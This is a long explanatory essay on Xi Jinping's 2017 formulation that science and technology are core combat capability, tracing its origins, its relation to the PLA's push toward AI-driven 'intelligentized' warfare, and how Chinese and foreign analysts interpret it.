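# "Science and technology are core combat capability": Xi Jinping's formulation and China's military use of AI

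## What does the phrase say, and where does it come from?

"Science and technology are core combat capability" (科技是核心战斗力, *keji shi hexin zhandouli*) is a statement by Xi Jinping, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, about what gives China's armed forces their power to fight. Xi said it to three military academies in July 2017 and to a Party Congress that October, and in January 2021 he signed a training order that contains it. Analysts outside China often cite the statement to explain why the armed forces prioritize artificial intelligence, although it does not mention AI.

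"Combat capability" translates 战斗力, a compound of "combat" and "force" that other translators render as "combat power" or "combat effectiveness". It is the ordinary military word for an army's power to fight, which includes much more than weapons. Xi even applied it to the Communist Party in his report to the 19th Party Congress in 2017. The bilingual text on the website of CSIS, a research institute in Washington, translates it there as "energy to fight". A Party Congress report is the policy statement that the Party leader delivers every five years, and its wording guides officials until the next one. In the same 2017 report, Xi told the military to treat combat capability as the criterion in all its work, so whatever counts as core combat capability ought to rank high when officers decide what to spend time and money on.

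The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Party and dates from 1927, twenty-two years before the People's Republic. China Daily's *Xi Jinping delivers report to CPC congress, stressing socialism* (2017) puts its strength at about two million. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body with overall leadership of the military. Under it, regional theatre commands run operations with forces that the services build. The Chinese text of the congress report, Xi's *习近平总书记十九大报告*, lists the Party's "absolute leadership" over the army as one of fourteen basic principles. Xi also puts obedience before the ability to fight and win when he describes the army he wants, as in his speech of 1 August 2017, published in official English as *Build Our Military into a World-Class Force* (2025).

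In such an army, officers have to study what the leader says and show that they are acting on it. For example, an undated study text, *建设一支听党指挥能打胜仗作风优良的人民军队*, quotes Xi telling the whole army to grasp accurately his one-sentence goal for the PLA (obey the Party, win, behave well) and use it to direct military construction, reform and preparation for conflict. Some of the study material is internal. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has posted a speech from Xi's *Xi Jinping On Strengthening and Revitalizing the Armed Forces*, a volume for officers at regimental level and above. Its cover is marked "included in handover", apparently because the copy stays with the post when its holder moves on. Xi gave the speech on 3 November 2017, sixteen days after he delivered the congress report, and in it he reminded officers that the report's passage on sovereignty and territorial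 integrity had drawn the loudest applause.

In *中国共産党第 19 回全国代表大会の基礎的分析*, an analysis for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Yamaguchi (2017) points out that "thought" (思想) is an important term in Party language, and that the military teachings of Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping were called "thought" before Xi's were. Xi's sentence on technology also uses the word, but in the plainer sense of an idea that troops should hold. The sentence is one line in a much larger body of teaching on strengthening the army.

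### The official record, 2017 to 2021

The earliest use found is from 19 July 2017, when Xi presented flags to three institutions that the PLA had just reorganized: the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. State television led its news with the ceremony, according to CCAS's *Xi Jinping Issues New Instructions to PLA Research and Educational Institutes*, a note from an Indian research centre. The Chinese wording was 科技是现代战争的核心战斗力, "science and technology are the core combat capability of modern war". It appears in a list of ten Xi quotations, Guangde Science and Technology Bureau's *科技是核心战斗力！习近平这样谈科技强军* (2022), which a city government in Anhui province republished for Army Day. The list links the quotation to the whole day's programme (flags, formal instructions, then a symposium at which Xi also spoke), so it does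 not show at which point he said it.

*Keep eye to future, Xi urges* (Zhao, 2017), the China Daily report of the event, places the remarks at the ceremony and loosely paraphrases them as saying that science and technology "determine military combat capabilities". The paraphrase gives English readers no sign that the original is a set phrase.

Xi was speaking to institutions that do research and teaching. Zhao writes that the ceremony seemed to complete a reshuffle that had cut the PLA's schools from 74 to 43, and that the new head of the Academy of Military Science, Yang Xuejun, specialized in supercomputing. The sentence opened Xi's argument about how such institutions should work. He went on to say that to gain the initiative in military competition, the PLA had to put more effort into invigorating the army through science and technology (科技兴军), look to innovation for combat capability,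 and change how it generates that capability so that innovation drives the process.

Xi's report to the 19th Party Congress on 18 October 2017 repeated the idea without the words "of modern war", and now presented it as something for the PLA to adopt: 树立科技是核心战斗力的思想, literally "establish the idea that science and technology are core combat capability". Xinhua, the state news agency, published the report in Chinese and English as *党的十九大报告(双语全文)* (2017), which translates the passage as "technology is the core combat capability".

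That version omits "science". The Chinese 科技 is short for 科学技术, "science and technology", and the translators knew this. Earlier in the same report they use both nouns for 科技 in a passage on China's space laboratory and its giant radio telescope, and two paragraphs after the sentence in question they write of "defense-related science, technology, and industry". It is unclear why they dropped "science" here. Without it the claim is narrower, and an English reader will easily take it to be about equipment, whereas the Chinese also covers research. "The core combat capability" also suggests that there is only one, while the Chinese, which has no articles, does not specify.

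The surrounding paragraph reads more like a plan for personnel and organisation than a weapons programme. It starts with Party building in the military and an honours system, goes on to officers' careers, the position of civilian staff and the terms of military service, and ends with discipline and the rule of law. Xi follows the sentence on technology with calls for major technological innovation, independent innovation and a better system for training military personnel, all to build an "innovative" people's army. His call to speed up military "intelligentization", the PLA's term for the move to AI-centred warfare, comes in the next paragraph.

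The third use is in CMC Order No. 1 of 2021, a training order that Xi signed that January. PLA Daily (2021), the army's newspaper, quotes it as calling on the forces to deepen training through science and technology, to 强化科技是核心战斗力思想 ("strengthen the idea that science and technology are core combat capability"), and to raise the technological content of training substantially. A CMC order binds commanders at once, whereas a congress report sets a direction for five years. This order also applied the idea to training, which every unit carries out.

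It is harder to tell how units interpreted the order. PLA Daily describes troops from the snowbound north to the South China Sea moving as soon as they heard it, but an army newspaper would be expected to write this way about an order from its commander-in-chief, and it gives no measure of how training changed. The examples on the same page are more instructive. Some are modest, which suggests a very broad idea of how science and technology add to combat capability. Alongside aircraft carriers and the J-20 fighter, the page includes a Rocket Force sergeant who devised a fire-fighting system for his unit's positions, a soldier in Xinjiang whose repair tool cut the time needed to fix a damaged tank by nearly a third, and a young member of the armed police who built a timer for shooting practice.

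### Before July 2017 and after January 2021

Xi may well have used the phrase before July 2017. 市科技系统主题教育领导小组办公室's *习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编* (2023), a long chronological collection of his remarks on innovation that a municipal office compiled for a Party study campaign, includes the phrase under October 2017 but not in its entries for 2013 or for September 2016 to June 2017. In those earlier entries, Xi makes the same case in other words. In November 2013 he told the National University of Defense Technology that science and technology were having an ever deeper influence on the form of war, and that truly core technology is not for sale. On 12 March 2017 he told the PLA's delegates to the national legislature to look to innovation for combat capability, a slogan he repeated in July.

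That absence proves little, since the compilers left out the July speech and may have left out others. The Guangde list goes back to November 2015, when Xi wanted innovation to contribute more to the growth of combat capability but did not use the phrase. The speech in the internal volume for officers does not contain the phrase either, and it dates from November 2017, too late to show an earlier use. Xi was using the phrase by July 2017, though an earlier example may still be found.

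The evidence from after the training order is second-hand. In July 2021 PLA Daily called the October 2017 sentence a "major thesis" (重大论断), but the quotation it set apart on the page was one from August 2017 about raising the contribution of innovation to combat capability. The Guangde list still used the phrase in its headline on 1 August 2022. Seven of its ten quotations are later than July 2017, the last from 28 July 2022, and none of those seven repeats the phrase. In them Xi talks about the technological content of the army, turning a technological advantage into an operational one, and the scientific literacy of officers and soldiers.

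The phrase was certainly in official use from 2017 to 2021, but its place in what the leadership has said since, especially in 2025 and 2026, is not established. Wang Zhigang, then minister of science and technology, highlighted a line from the 2022 Party Congress about the country as a whole in a preface that appears on a Chinese Academy of Sciences website as *新时代科技创新工作的根本遵循和行动指南*. The line describes education, science and technology, and talent as the basic and strategic support of a modern socialist country. The National University of Defense Technology's *岁月如歌(40)| 《烽火》相传·砺剑新程* (2025) marks the eighth anniversary of Xi's 2017 instructions with a song, but this is weaker evidence of current use than repeating the phrase would be. Official language has also acquired newer terms, such as "new-quality combat forces" (新质战斗力).

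### Deng's sentence and Jiang's slogan

Chinese readers will recognize the pattern of Xi's sentence from Deng Xiaoping's 1988 declaration that 科学技术是第一生产力, "science and technology are the primary productive force". In Marxist economics, productive forces are the labour, tools, materials and knowledge that a society uses to produce things. Yang (2021), in *论科学技术是第一生产力*, treats Deng's ranking of science and technology as a major development of that theory, and adds that its practical purpose was to provide an intellectual basis for a national strategy of development through science and education. Xi's version shortens the subject, changes "primary" to "core", and replaces 生产力 (productive force) with 战斗力 (combat force), which rhymes with it in Chinese.

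Xi quoted Deng's line to the foreign advisers of a Tsinghua University school in October 2013. In March 2017, four months before the flag ceremony, he told the PLA delegates that the country's strategic competitiveness, society's productive forces and the army's combat capability were becoming more and more closely linked. In April 2018 he wanted officials to understand the inner relationship between productive force and combat capability, and between market and battlefield. He does not say in any of these remarks that his own sentence comes from Deng's, but it is fairly safe to infer that it does.

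Wang's preface traces a different lineage, from Marxist remarks on science as a revolutionary force, through Deng's sentence, to Xi's thesis that innovation is the primary driving force of development. That thesis is the civilian successor to Deng's sentence, and the sentence about combat capability seems to be a related military formulation.

The phrase's other ancestor is the slogan 科技强军, "strengthen the army through science and technology". Deng had already said that China's science and technology were far behind the world's best and that its army, though large, was not good enough at modern war. *胡溫體制下軍事現代化的繼承與革新*, a chapter from National Chengchi University in Taiwan, quotes those remarks and describes how the high-technology wars of the 1990s then moved the PLA away from "people's war", Mao's reliance on mass and mobilization, and towards modernization built around 科技强军. Jiang Zemin,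 who chaired the CMC from 1989 to 2004, set out a three-step plan for modernizing the forces in December 1997, according to *江澤民時期軍文關係之研究*, another study from the same university. General Ding Henggao, who ran the state commission for defence science and industry, argued in *Reforming Defense Science, Technology, and Industry* (1994) that a "high-tech regional war" required faster research and development of new weapons.

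The slogan was in routine use by Xi's first years in office. Science and Technology Daily (2013) used it as the title of its military page, with the English "Strengthen the military with S&T", above short items on field-kitchen training and the ornamental stones at a naval air division's new housing. In his congress report Xi used 科技兴军, which replaces "strengthen" with "invigorate", but by 1 July 2021 he was using the older form again, as the Guangde list shows.

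Much of what Xi said in 2017 was therefore decades old, but he changed how the slogan relates technology to military strength. Jiang's slogan treats technology as a means of strengthening the army, while Xi's defines science and technology as a core part of combat capability itself. Because the PLA is supposed to judge all its work by combat capability, this definition moves research and technical training from a supporting role to the centre of the army's purpose, at least on paper. Li Li, a strategy researcher at the PLA National Defense University, said in August 2017 that Xi stresses science and technology because he believes they will decide the next war (Zhao, 2017, *Xi praises military's history*).

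Xi has also used "core" for things other than science and technology, though. When he visited the National University of Defense Technology in November 2013, he said that money and equipment were real problems in preparing for war, but that the "most core" problem (最核心的问题) was people. A state can raise its spending and develop the equipment it lacks, he said, but neither is any use without talented people.

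## How is the phrase connected with artificial intelligence?

The sentence on science and technology in Xi's 2017 congress report comes one paragraph before his call to speed up military intelligentization (加快军事智能化发展), but he does not say how the two are connected. He begins the later paragraph by stating that an army exists to prepare for war, then lists what readiness requires, including new types of combat forces, realistic training and the use of military power. Intelligentization comes near the end of the list, just before joint operations that rely on the "network information system", which links the PLA's sensors, headquarters and weapons.

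The military section does not contain the ordinary Chinese word for AI, 人工智能. Xi uses that word more than twenty pages earlier, in the part on the economy, where he wants to merge the internet, big data and AI with the real economy.

Xi set out the slogan and the AI policy in the same section of one speech. This is good evidence that they belonged to one programme of modernization, but much weaker evidence that the policy came from the slogan. An officer who read the two paragraphs together could argue that science and technology are core combat capability, that all military work must serve combat capability, and that the PLA should therefore give priority to AI. But Xi does not make that argument, and it would work equally well for jet engines or satellites. To single out AI, the officer would also have to assume that it will matter more than other technologies in the next war, as the PLA's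 theory of how war changes holds.

### Mechanized, informatized and intelligentized war

PLA theorists divide modern war into stages. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (Iida 2020), a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, starts from the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a book from the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The book lists matter, energy and information as the elements of war. In mechanized war, an army wins by using matter and energy to destroy people and equipment, with tanks, guns and aircraft. In informatized war, the advantage moves to the side whose sensors and networks give its units a better shared picture of the battlefield. In intelligentized war, machines also do part of the interpreting and deciding.

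Zhang Shuangxi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, explained the last step in an interview for PLA Daily with Li Jiaqi, Li Long and Cheng Xue (2026), *走好中国特色人工智能创新发展之路*. Zhang said that older information technology solved the problem of moving information quickly, while AI brings "autonomous cognition". In Zhang's example of weather forecasting, early computers could store and transmit the data, but scientists had to do the analysis themselves, and one forecast took a very long time. An intelligent system can carry out the whole sequence of sensing, deciding and acting.

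According to Iida, PLA writers expect commanders and AI to make decisions jointly, each making up for the other's weaknesses. They expect unmanned systems to do most of the fighting at the front, while people withdraw to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns. They also expect the battlefield to extend to the "cognitive domain", the perceptions and judgment of the enemy's leaders and commanders. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found much the same expectations in about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023.

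Wargaming is another use of AI. In the PLA Daily article *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用*, Li Shuwu (2026) wants simulations that let theorists run future battles repeatedly and learn from each run. Li also wants software to break abstract theory into modules that units can call up, combine and test.

The PLA is pursuing the stages of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization at the same time. In the 2017 report, Xi called for mechanization to be basically complete and informatization to have made major progress by 2020, and for faster intelligentization. One practical reason to work on all three together is that a drone boat, for example, needs a reliable engine and a data link before clever software is much use.

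Some Chinese scholars do not accept that intelligentized war is a separate stage. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, Jia and Wang (2020), two civilian academics in Beijing, describe current AI as a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. They expect it to improve individual weapons, make unmanned weapons cheaper, decentralize the chain of command into networks and speed up the cycle of observation and decision. They think this would still be informatized war, fought with intelligent units. If they are right, AI is an important improvement to the force the PLA was already building, and the case for ranking it above every other technology is weaker.

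In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) writes that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's National Defense University, presents intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. Mayer calls this a decisive turn in doctrine. "Doctrine" may be too strong a word, since the book is influential in officer education but is not an order.

### One targeting decision in two kinds of force

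Suppose a commander wants to hit a missile launcher that changes position every twenty minutes. In an informatized force, a drone films a vehicle under some trees, a radar detects movement on a nearby road and a listening post intercepts a radio signal. The network delivers all three reports to headquarters within seconds. An analyst there decides whether they concern the same vehicle, and whether it is a launcher or a lorry. Another officer works out which guns, missiles or aircraft can reach it, and a third checks for friendly troops in the way. The commander then chooses a weapon, and the network sends the order to the unit in seconds. Nearly all the delay comes from the staff work, and if that takes more than twenty minutes, the launcher will have moved.

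An intelligentized force would have the same sensors and the same network. Software would compare the three reports, estimate how likely they are to show a launcher, predict its next position and rank the available weapons by how soon they could arrive and what else they might be needed for. Zhang Xicheng (2026) refers to this kind of work in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, an essay in PLA Daily, when he writes that algorithms are deeply involved in allocating fire. The commander would approve or reject the recommendation. If it was approved, an unmanned aircraft already in the area would strike and send back pictures, which the software would use for its next recommendation. The staff would check the software's work instead of doing it all themselves, and the decision might take two minutes.

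The faster process can also spread a mistake faster. If the enemy has put out a decoy with a working radio, the commander may see it at the top of a ranked list and have little time to question it. Takagi found that the risks PLA writers discuss include unreliable data, manipulation by an adversary and loss of human control.

They differ on how long the commander should stay in the process. The joint decisions that Iida describes keep a person involved. Hope, in *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, quotes a December 2025 PLA Daily piece whose authors see decision-making moving towards a "human-out-of-the-loop" model. They work at the Academy of Military Science and the Nanjing Political Academy, which gives the idea some institutional standing, but they are describing a trend, not announcing a policy.

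### How the PLA arrived at AI

The PLA was interested in AI before the earliest known use of Xi's sentence. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that Chinese strategists have long treated as a model of war. Military researchers then held a workshop on the match and what it implied for command decisions. The American analyst Elsa Kania, who documents the episode in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), treats AlphaGo's success as a turning point in PLA thinking. Go has far too many possible positions for a machine to search them all, so AlphaGo's ability to choose good moves anyway suggested that a similar program might help a commander. The analogy with war is limited, because both Go players see the whole board and neither can break the rules.

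Worry about the United States also pushed China toward military AI. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced what became known as the Third Offset Strategy, which aimed to counter rivals' growing missile forces by gaining a new technological lead, in large part through autonomous systems and AI. The PLA had spent two decades catching up in precision weapons and networks, and it now faced the prospect of falling behind again just as it was closing the gap.

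China's civilian cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan on 20 July 2017, one day after Xi's remarks at the flag ceremony. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it included support for command decisions, wargaming and defence equipment. A plan of that size takes many months to prepare, so Xi's sentence at the ceremony can hardly have prompted it. More likely, both came out of a wider push for innovation that was already under way.

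In October 2017, the month of the Party Congress, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi made the military case for AI. He headed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, which looks for promising military technologies. He expected AI to change how forces organize, fight, equip themselves and generate combat capability, and he argued that such a change gives a latecomer the chance to overtake. When the form of war changes, the leading military's large investment in older weapons counts for less, and may even hold it back, because its officers and suppliers have reasons to protect what they have. Liu's argument supplies a reason, missing from Xi's sentence, to single out AI from other technologies.

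The overtaking argument holds only if the latecomer can build the new technology at least as quickly as the leader. In *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, an analysis from a defence research institute in Taiwan, Chai and Hsieh (2024) agree that intelligentization gives China a "window of opportunity" to narrow its military gap with the United States. But they judge that American technology restrictions, among other factors, will keep China behind in military AI in the short term. They expect the PLA to compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation or by combining existing equipment in new ways.

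By November 2026 Zhang Xicheng was using the same image, overtaking on the bend (弯道超车), as a warning. He writes that a force that is half a beat slow in the new fields will rarely get another chance to overtake this way. Liu Guozhi had presented AI as an opportunity for latecomers, whereas Zhang Xicheng fears the consequences of coming late to AI.

### PLA writing on AI and combat capability

No article that derives AI policy from Xi's sentence has turned up in PLA Daily or in work from the academies. Such an article would settle much of this question, and one may well exist given how much the newspaper prints, but PLA authors clearly have other ways to argue for AI.

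Zhang Xicheng's essay addresses a closely related subject without using the phrase. He describes units that have received new equipment but still plan from old experience and use intelligent platforms with the habits of mechanized war. He warns that even an advanced device is only a "technological ornament" (科技摆件) if data does not flow between systems and units lack trained people. He states that building an intelligent system does not by itself produce combat capability, and that troops have to test the technology in realistic exercises against an opponent. This is slightly at odds with a slogan that makes science and technology core combat capability, although the two are compatible if the slogan sets a priority and Zhang Xicheng is describing how to meet it. As a signed commentary in the army's newspaper, the essay shows what an author may say in public about the PLA's shortcomings, but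 it does not commit the leadership to anything.

Li Shuwu's article has a similar standing. It says that intelligent technology is reshaping how combat capability is generated, which links AI to the key term in Xi's sentence, but it is mainly about military theory and how to put it into practice. PLA writers apply the language of combat capability broadly. Another PLA Daily article, published in January 2026 and summarized in Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare*, describes advanced theory itself as a fundamental source of combat power and also lists data, algorithms and networks among the decisive factors in combat.

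PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) draws a different justification from Marxist theory. It opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical advances, once armies use them, force changes in the way they fight, often against their commanders' wishes, and applies this to AI. Engels is an impeccable authority for a Party army, and his remark suits the purpose better than Xi's sentence because it explains why a commander who dislikes the new technology will have to adapt anyway.

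The most explicit attempt to apply Xi's words to military AI comes from a civilian, Sun Bailin, who advises the Chinese Association of Automation. In *强军利器的人工智能技术* (2026), a technical journal article, Sun quotes Xi on intelligent manufacturing and on combining AI research with industrial innovation, then says that the same instruction applies to the military. This extension is Sun's own, and it is based on Xi's remarks on industry, not on the sentence about combat capability.

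The institutions that heard Xi's remarks in July 2017 have all been active on AI since. The Academy of Military Science employs Zhang Shuangxi, and the National Defense University published the 2020 strategy text. Shi Haiming, an associate professor at the National University of Defense Technology, has argued in Study Times, a newspaper of the Central Party School, that AI will upgrade the entire military chain, according to the summary *military AI key to future wars*. They had professional reasons to study AI whatever Xi said at the ceremony, so their work shows that his phrase and the AI agenda had the same audience, but not that one led to the other.

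### Official language from 2019 to 2026

The leadership's wording has become more specific about AI since 2017. *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* (2022), an article on the Australian commentary site The Strategist, notes that a 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized war as approaching. In his report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, Xi called for unmanned, intelligent combat forces and for study of the characteristics of informatized and intelligentized warfare. According to the article, the call for study suggests that the leadership had not yet settled on a doctrine for intelligentized war. That reading is reasonable, and it suggests that the National Defense University's textbook had gone beyond approved guidance.

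The 2022 report was also less urgent in one respect. In 2017 Xi had asked for faster intelligentization, but now he asked for the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. The Strategist suggests that some in the PLA wanted to consolidate the first two before rushing into the third, or that the wording reflects competition over the budget. The change could also just describe how the work has to proceed. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the American research organization RAND, also identifies integration as the key to the PLA's goals for intelligentization.

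The Strategist also notes that Xi kept promoting the transformation of science and technology into combat capabilities. In the 2017 sentence, science and technology are themselves core combat capability. If the PLA still has to transform them, it can fail to do so, which is what worries Zhang Xicheng.

The term with the most official attention in recent years is "new-quality combat forces" (新质战斗力). "Combat forces" here translates 战斗力, the same word translated as "combat capability" in Xi's earlier sentence, so the connection is lost in English. Hope traces Xi's first use of the term to a CMC conference in January 2019, and its wider fame to March 2024, when Xi called for new-quality combat forces and "new quality productive forces" to reinforce each other. The same pairing of productive force and combat force links Xi's 2017 sentence with Deng's.

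AI was not always part of the term. A 2015 definition in People's Daily referred to combat capability built on information systems, or informatized war. In May 2024 a PLA Daily author explained the "quality" as informatized, intelligent and precise, and in June another described a novel form of combat capability that comes from emerging technology and new operational concepts. By then AI had a prominent place. Liu Zhen's *Chinese military researchers zero in on AI-driven navy, space combat* reports on a series in Study Times in which PLA researchers made AI a priority for the new forces and expected AI-powered systems to change the rules of war. The December 2025 article that Hope quotes calls for algorithms at every stage of the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. It also warns that relying too heavily on certain technologies could commit the PLA to a path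 that is difficult to leave.

The term entered the documents that guide state planning in late 2025, when the Party's Central Committee used it in its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) and General Zhang Youxia, then a vice-chair of the CMC, called for substantive breakthroughs in new-quality combat forces. These texts have far more authority than essays by military scholars, but they do not limit the term to AI. Hope lists bionic robots, brain science and smart ammunition among the technologies that PLA scholars attach to it.

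Xi gave his most direct recent instruction on 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), he called combat capabilities the "ultimate objective and testing criterion" of military modernization. He then asked for more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and further development of the network information system, to gradually build an intelligent military system. In Xinhua's Chinese report, the two statements are consecutive sentences in one paragraph, so Xi put AI closer to combat capability here than he had in 2017. The report does not include the 2017 sentence, but it lists the older slogan 科技强军 among policies pursued since 2012. Xinhua was summarizing the speech, so Xi may have said more than it printed.

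"Gradually" (逐步) suggests less haste than the "speed up" of 2017, though PLA Daily's writers still write with urgency. A month before the session, the newspaper published *以系统思维推进无人智能作战力量建设* (2026), which described building unmanned intelligent forces as a reconstruction of technology, theory, organization and thinking together.

The PLA uses the same vocabulary differently for foreign audiences. On 6 December 2026, the day before the Zhuhai airshow opened, the PLA Air Force held a seminar on unmanned intelligent technologies for representatives of more than thirty countries. Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026) quotes an air force official saying that countries need to work together on governance. The organizers also showcased unmanned products, and low-cost development was among the topics.

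## How do analysts outside China interpret it?

The specialists who write most about Chinese military technology tend to cite other remarks by Xi, and the 2017 sentence is hard to find in their work. Kania's *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation* (2018), a research brief on AI and quantum technology, does not include it. On AI, Kania cites the State Council's plan, Liu Guozhi's argument about overtaking, and a call from the CMC's Joint Staff Department to use AI in planning and command. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts from Xi's call for faster intelligentization. Stokes (2024), in testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, relied on a March 2023 instruction about combat forces "in new domains and of new qualities". Kania or CSET may quote the 2017 sentence elsewhere, but these arguments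 do not depend on it.

The Podium Media's news report *Chinese President Signs Order For Training Of Armed Forces* (2021) includes the phrase "technology is the core combat capability" in its English account of that January's training order. VOA (2024), the US government's broadcaster, cited a PLA Daily report that lawmakers, after meeting Xi that March, had stressed the need to make technology a "core capability". This wording closely echoes the 2017 sentence and is the latest known use, though it comes from delegates and not from Xi.

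The same VOA report quotes Chung Chieh of the National Policy Foundation in Taipei, who thinks Xi's newer term, "new-quality combat capability", seems to refer to intelligent combat capability, based on what Xi said at the meeting and in earlier speeches. The report mentions both phrases, but its argument about AI is based on the newer one.

### Kania, Cheung and CSET

Kania starts from Chinese leaders' belief that a new revolution in military affairs is under way, meaning a change in technology and organization large enough to alter how armies fight. An essay from the Hoover Institution traces Xi's "innovation-driven" strategy to this assessment and describes the weapons behind the assessment as long-range, precise, smart, stealthy and unmanned. The United States led the previous revolution, which centred on information, and began with an undisputed advantage. Kania argues that the two countries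 start out much more evenly matched in AI, so the PLA can hope to overtake the American military instead of following it.

Kania describes AI as a "force multiplier", something that makes an army's existing forces more effective, but writes that China's prospects for success "remain to be seen". She writes that they depend on military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military work, which has a long and mixed record. Chinese companies such as Baidu and Tencent made their advances in AI before the state's plans appeared, so the PLA needed access to technology it had not created. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) adds that the weapons China advertises as autonomous or "intelligentized" have so far built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that outsiders find it hard to judge how sophisticated they are.

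The Government of Canada's *Chinese military innovation in emerging technologies* makes nearly the same case as Kania's 2018 brief and does not quote the 2017 sentence either. Several of its sentences match the brief almost word for word, so the two should count as one reading. Both also cover much more than AI. Kania gives quantum technology about as much space as AI, and the Canadian publication adds lasers, microwave weapons and railguns. Both present AI as one of the PLA's top priorities rather than the single highest.

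Tai Ming Cheung, who studies China's defence industry at the University of California, San Diego, gives technology a smaller role. His *The Cult of Innovation and the Transformation of Chinese Military Power* describes a strategy that combines reform, innovation and modernization. Reform restructures the defence establishment so that it can fight and stays politically reliable. Innovation supplies new ways and means of building military power, and modernization results when the PLA applies both to its forces.

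Technology is one of five kinds of innovation that Cheung finds in Xi's remarks, along with military theory, organization, creative thinking, and the relationship between the military and civilian sectors. Xi has said that innovation is harder in defence than elsewhere, which Cheung attributes to a conservative and insular military culture. Cheung also reports that Xi considers people the most critical factor. On this account, the PLA could acquire excellent software and still not become the force Xi wants if its officers did not reorganize around it.

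In *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, Cheung (2025) describes a national system in which the state develops strategic technology through authoritarian control and mass mobilization, now with more emphasis on original research than on copying. He compares the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party set up in 2023 to direct this work, to the centralized arrangements of the Cold War. His account of what sort of state could produce strategic technologies fits quite well with Kania's work, which mostly asks which technologies could change the military balance. But Cheung's focus on the whole system makes it harder to treat any one sentence of Xi's as an explanation of the programme.

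In a study of Chinese writing on military AI, CSET warns that high-level plans are poor indicators of what developers do in practice. It also warns that critics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk", meaning statements a speaker could make whether or not they were true. CSET therefore reads what PLA officers and people in the defence industry write about AI. An engineer who explains why a system fails in bad weather reveals more than a leader who praises technology. But these writers are not neutral, since an officer who wants funding for an AI project has good reason to repeat the leader's priorities and exaggerate what the project can do.

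### Slogan, strategic guidance and doctrine

Xi's sentence is not doctrine, so calling it a "doctrinal rationale" for AI is inaccurate. Suppose again that a commander is hunting a mobile missile launcher and software recommends a strike. The commander learns from Xi's sentence that technology matters, but would need doctrine to know who may approve the strike, what the staff must check first and what to do if the data link fails.

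The PLA also has strategic guidance, which falls between a slogan and doctrine. Its Military Strategic Guidelines set priorities for planning, force posture and modernization. Cheung notes that they are classified, so outsiders reconstruct them from white papers and Chinese officers' publications. The 2015 revision directed the PLA to prepare for "informatized local wars", especially at sea. The public record therefore suggests that the latest guidance when Xi addressed the academies in July 2017 was more about networks than AI.

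The PLA's formal doctrine changes slowly. Kania told the congressional commission in 2019 that the PLA had not fully revised its doctrine since 1999, well before AlphaGo or Xi's sentence. In *China's Military Is Becoming More Powerful by the Day*, Kania suggests that a gradual "revolution in doctrinal affairs" was still taking place over those two decades, although the operational regulations remained opaque. NIDS, the Japanese institute that published Yamaguchi's and Iida's studies, dates the PLA's promotion of "integrated joint operations", in which the services fight as one force, to the mid-2000s. It treats Xi's reorganization of the military as an attempt to make that concept work.

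The main change since Kania testified came in November 2020, when the CMC brought in a trial outline for joint operations (联合作战纲要), the top document in a new set of operational regulations. The full text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether, or how much, it covers AI. When CSET published its study of roadblocks, the PLA had released no official guidance on intelligentized warfare, and CSET called the available definitions "purposefully vague". It is therefore fair to call Xi's sentence an "official rationale", but to call it doctrinal, an analyst would need to find it, or rules derived from it, in the regulations.

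### Party loyalty and technology

Official texts put the Party's leadership over the armed forces ahead of technology, which anyone who takes the word "core" literally has to explain. At the Politburo study session of July 2026, Xi also said that it was imperative to uphold the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces. According to the report from China's State Council, he wanted more political loyalty, a continuing fight against corruption and better supervision of major projects. *The People's Liberation Army* (2025), from the Australian defence institute ASPI, is subtitled "Modernised but still mistrusted" and describes military purges that appear relentless.

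Some analysts take this further and argue that the PLA exists above all to keep the Party in power. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), an article from the US Marine Corps University, disputes that protecting the Party overrides the PLA's other missions. It concedes, however, that such views tend to have a better scholarly basis than the most hawkish ones, which hold that China could already take Taiwan even if the United States intervened.

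Technology can be the core of combat capability while combat capability remains subordinate to the Party. Loyalty determines who may command, and combat capability is the test of what the force can do, so a Party that expects to use its army has reason to demand both. Hope finds both demands in the writing on new-quality combat forces, where personnel must be competent and politically reliable.

This reply is weaker where the two demands conflict. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, a study for the German research institute SWP, points to mission command, in which a senior officer sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. PLA doctrine prescribes this, but Xi has centralized decision-making under himself and insists on strict Party discipline. Cheung sees a similar paradox in Xi's wish for officers who are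 bold and creative but also unquestioningly loyal.

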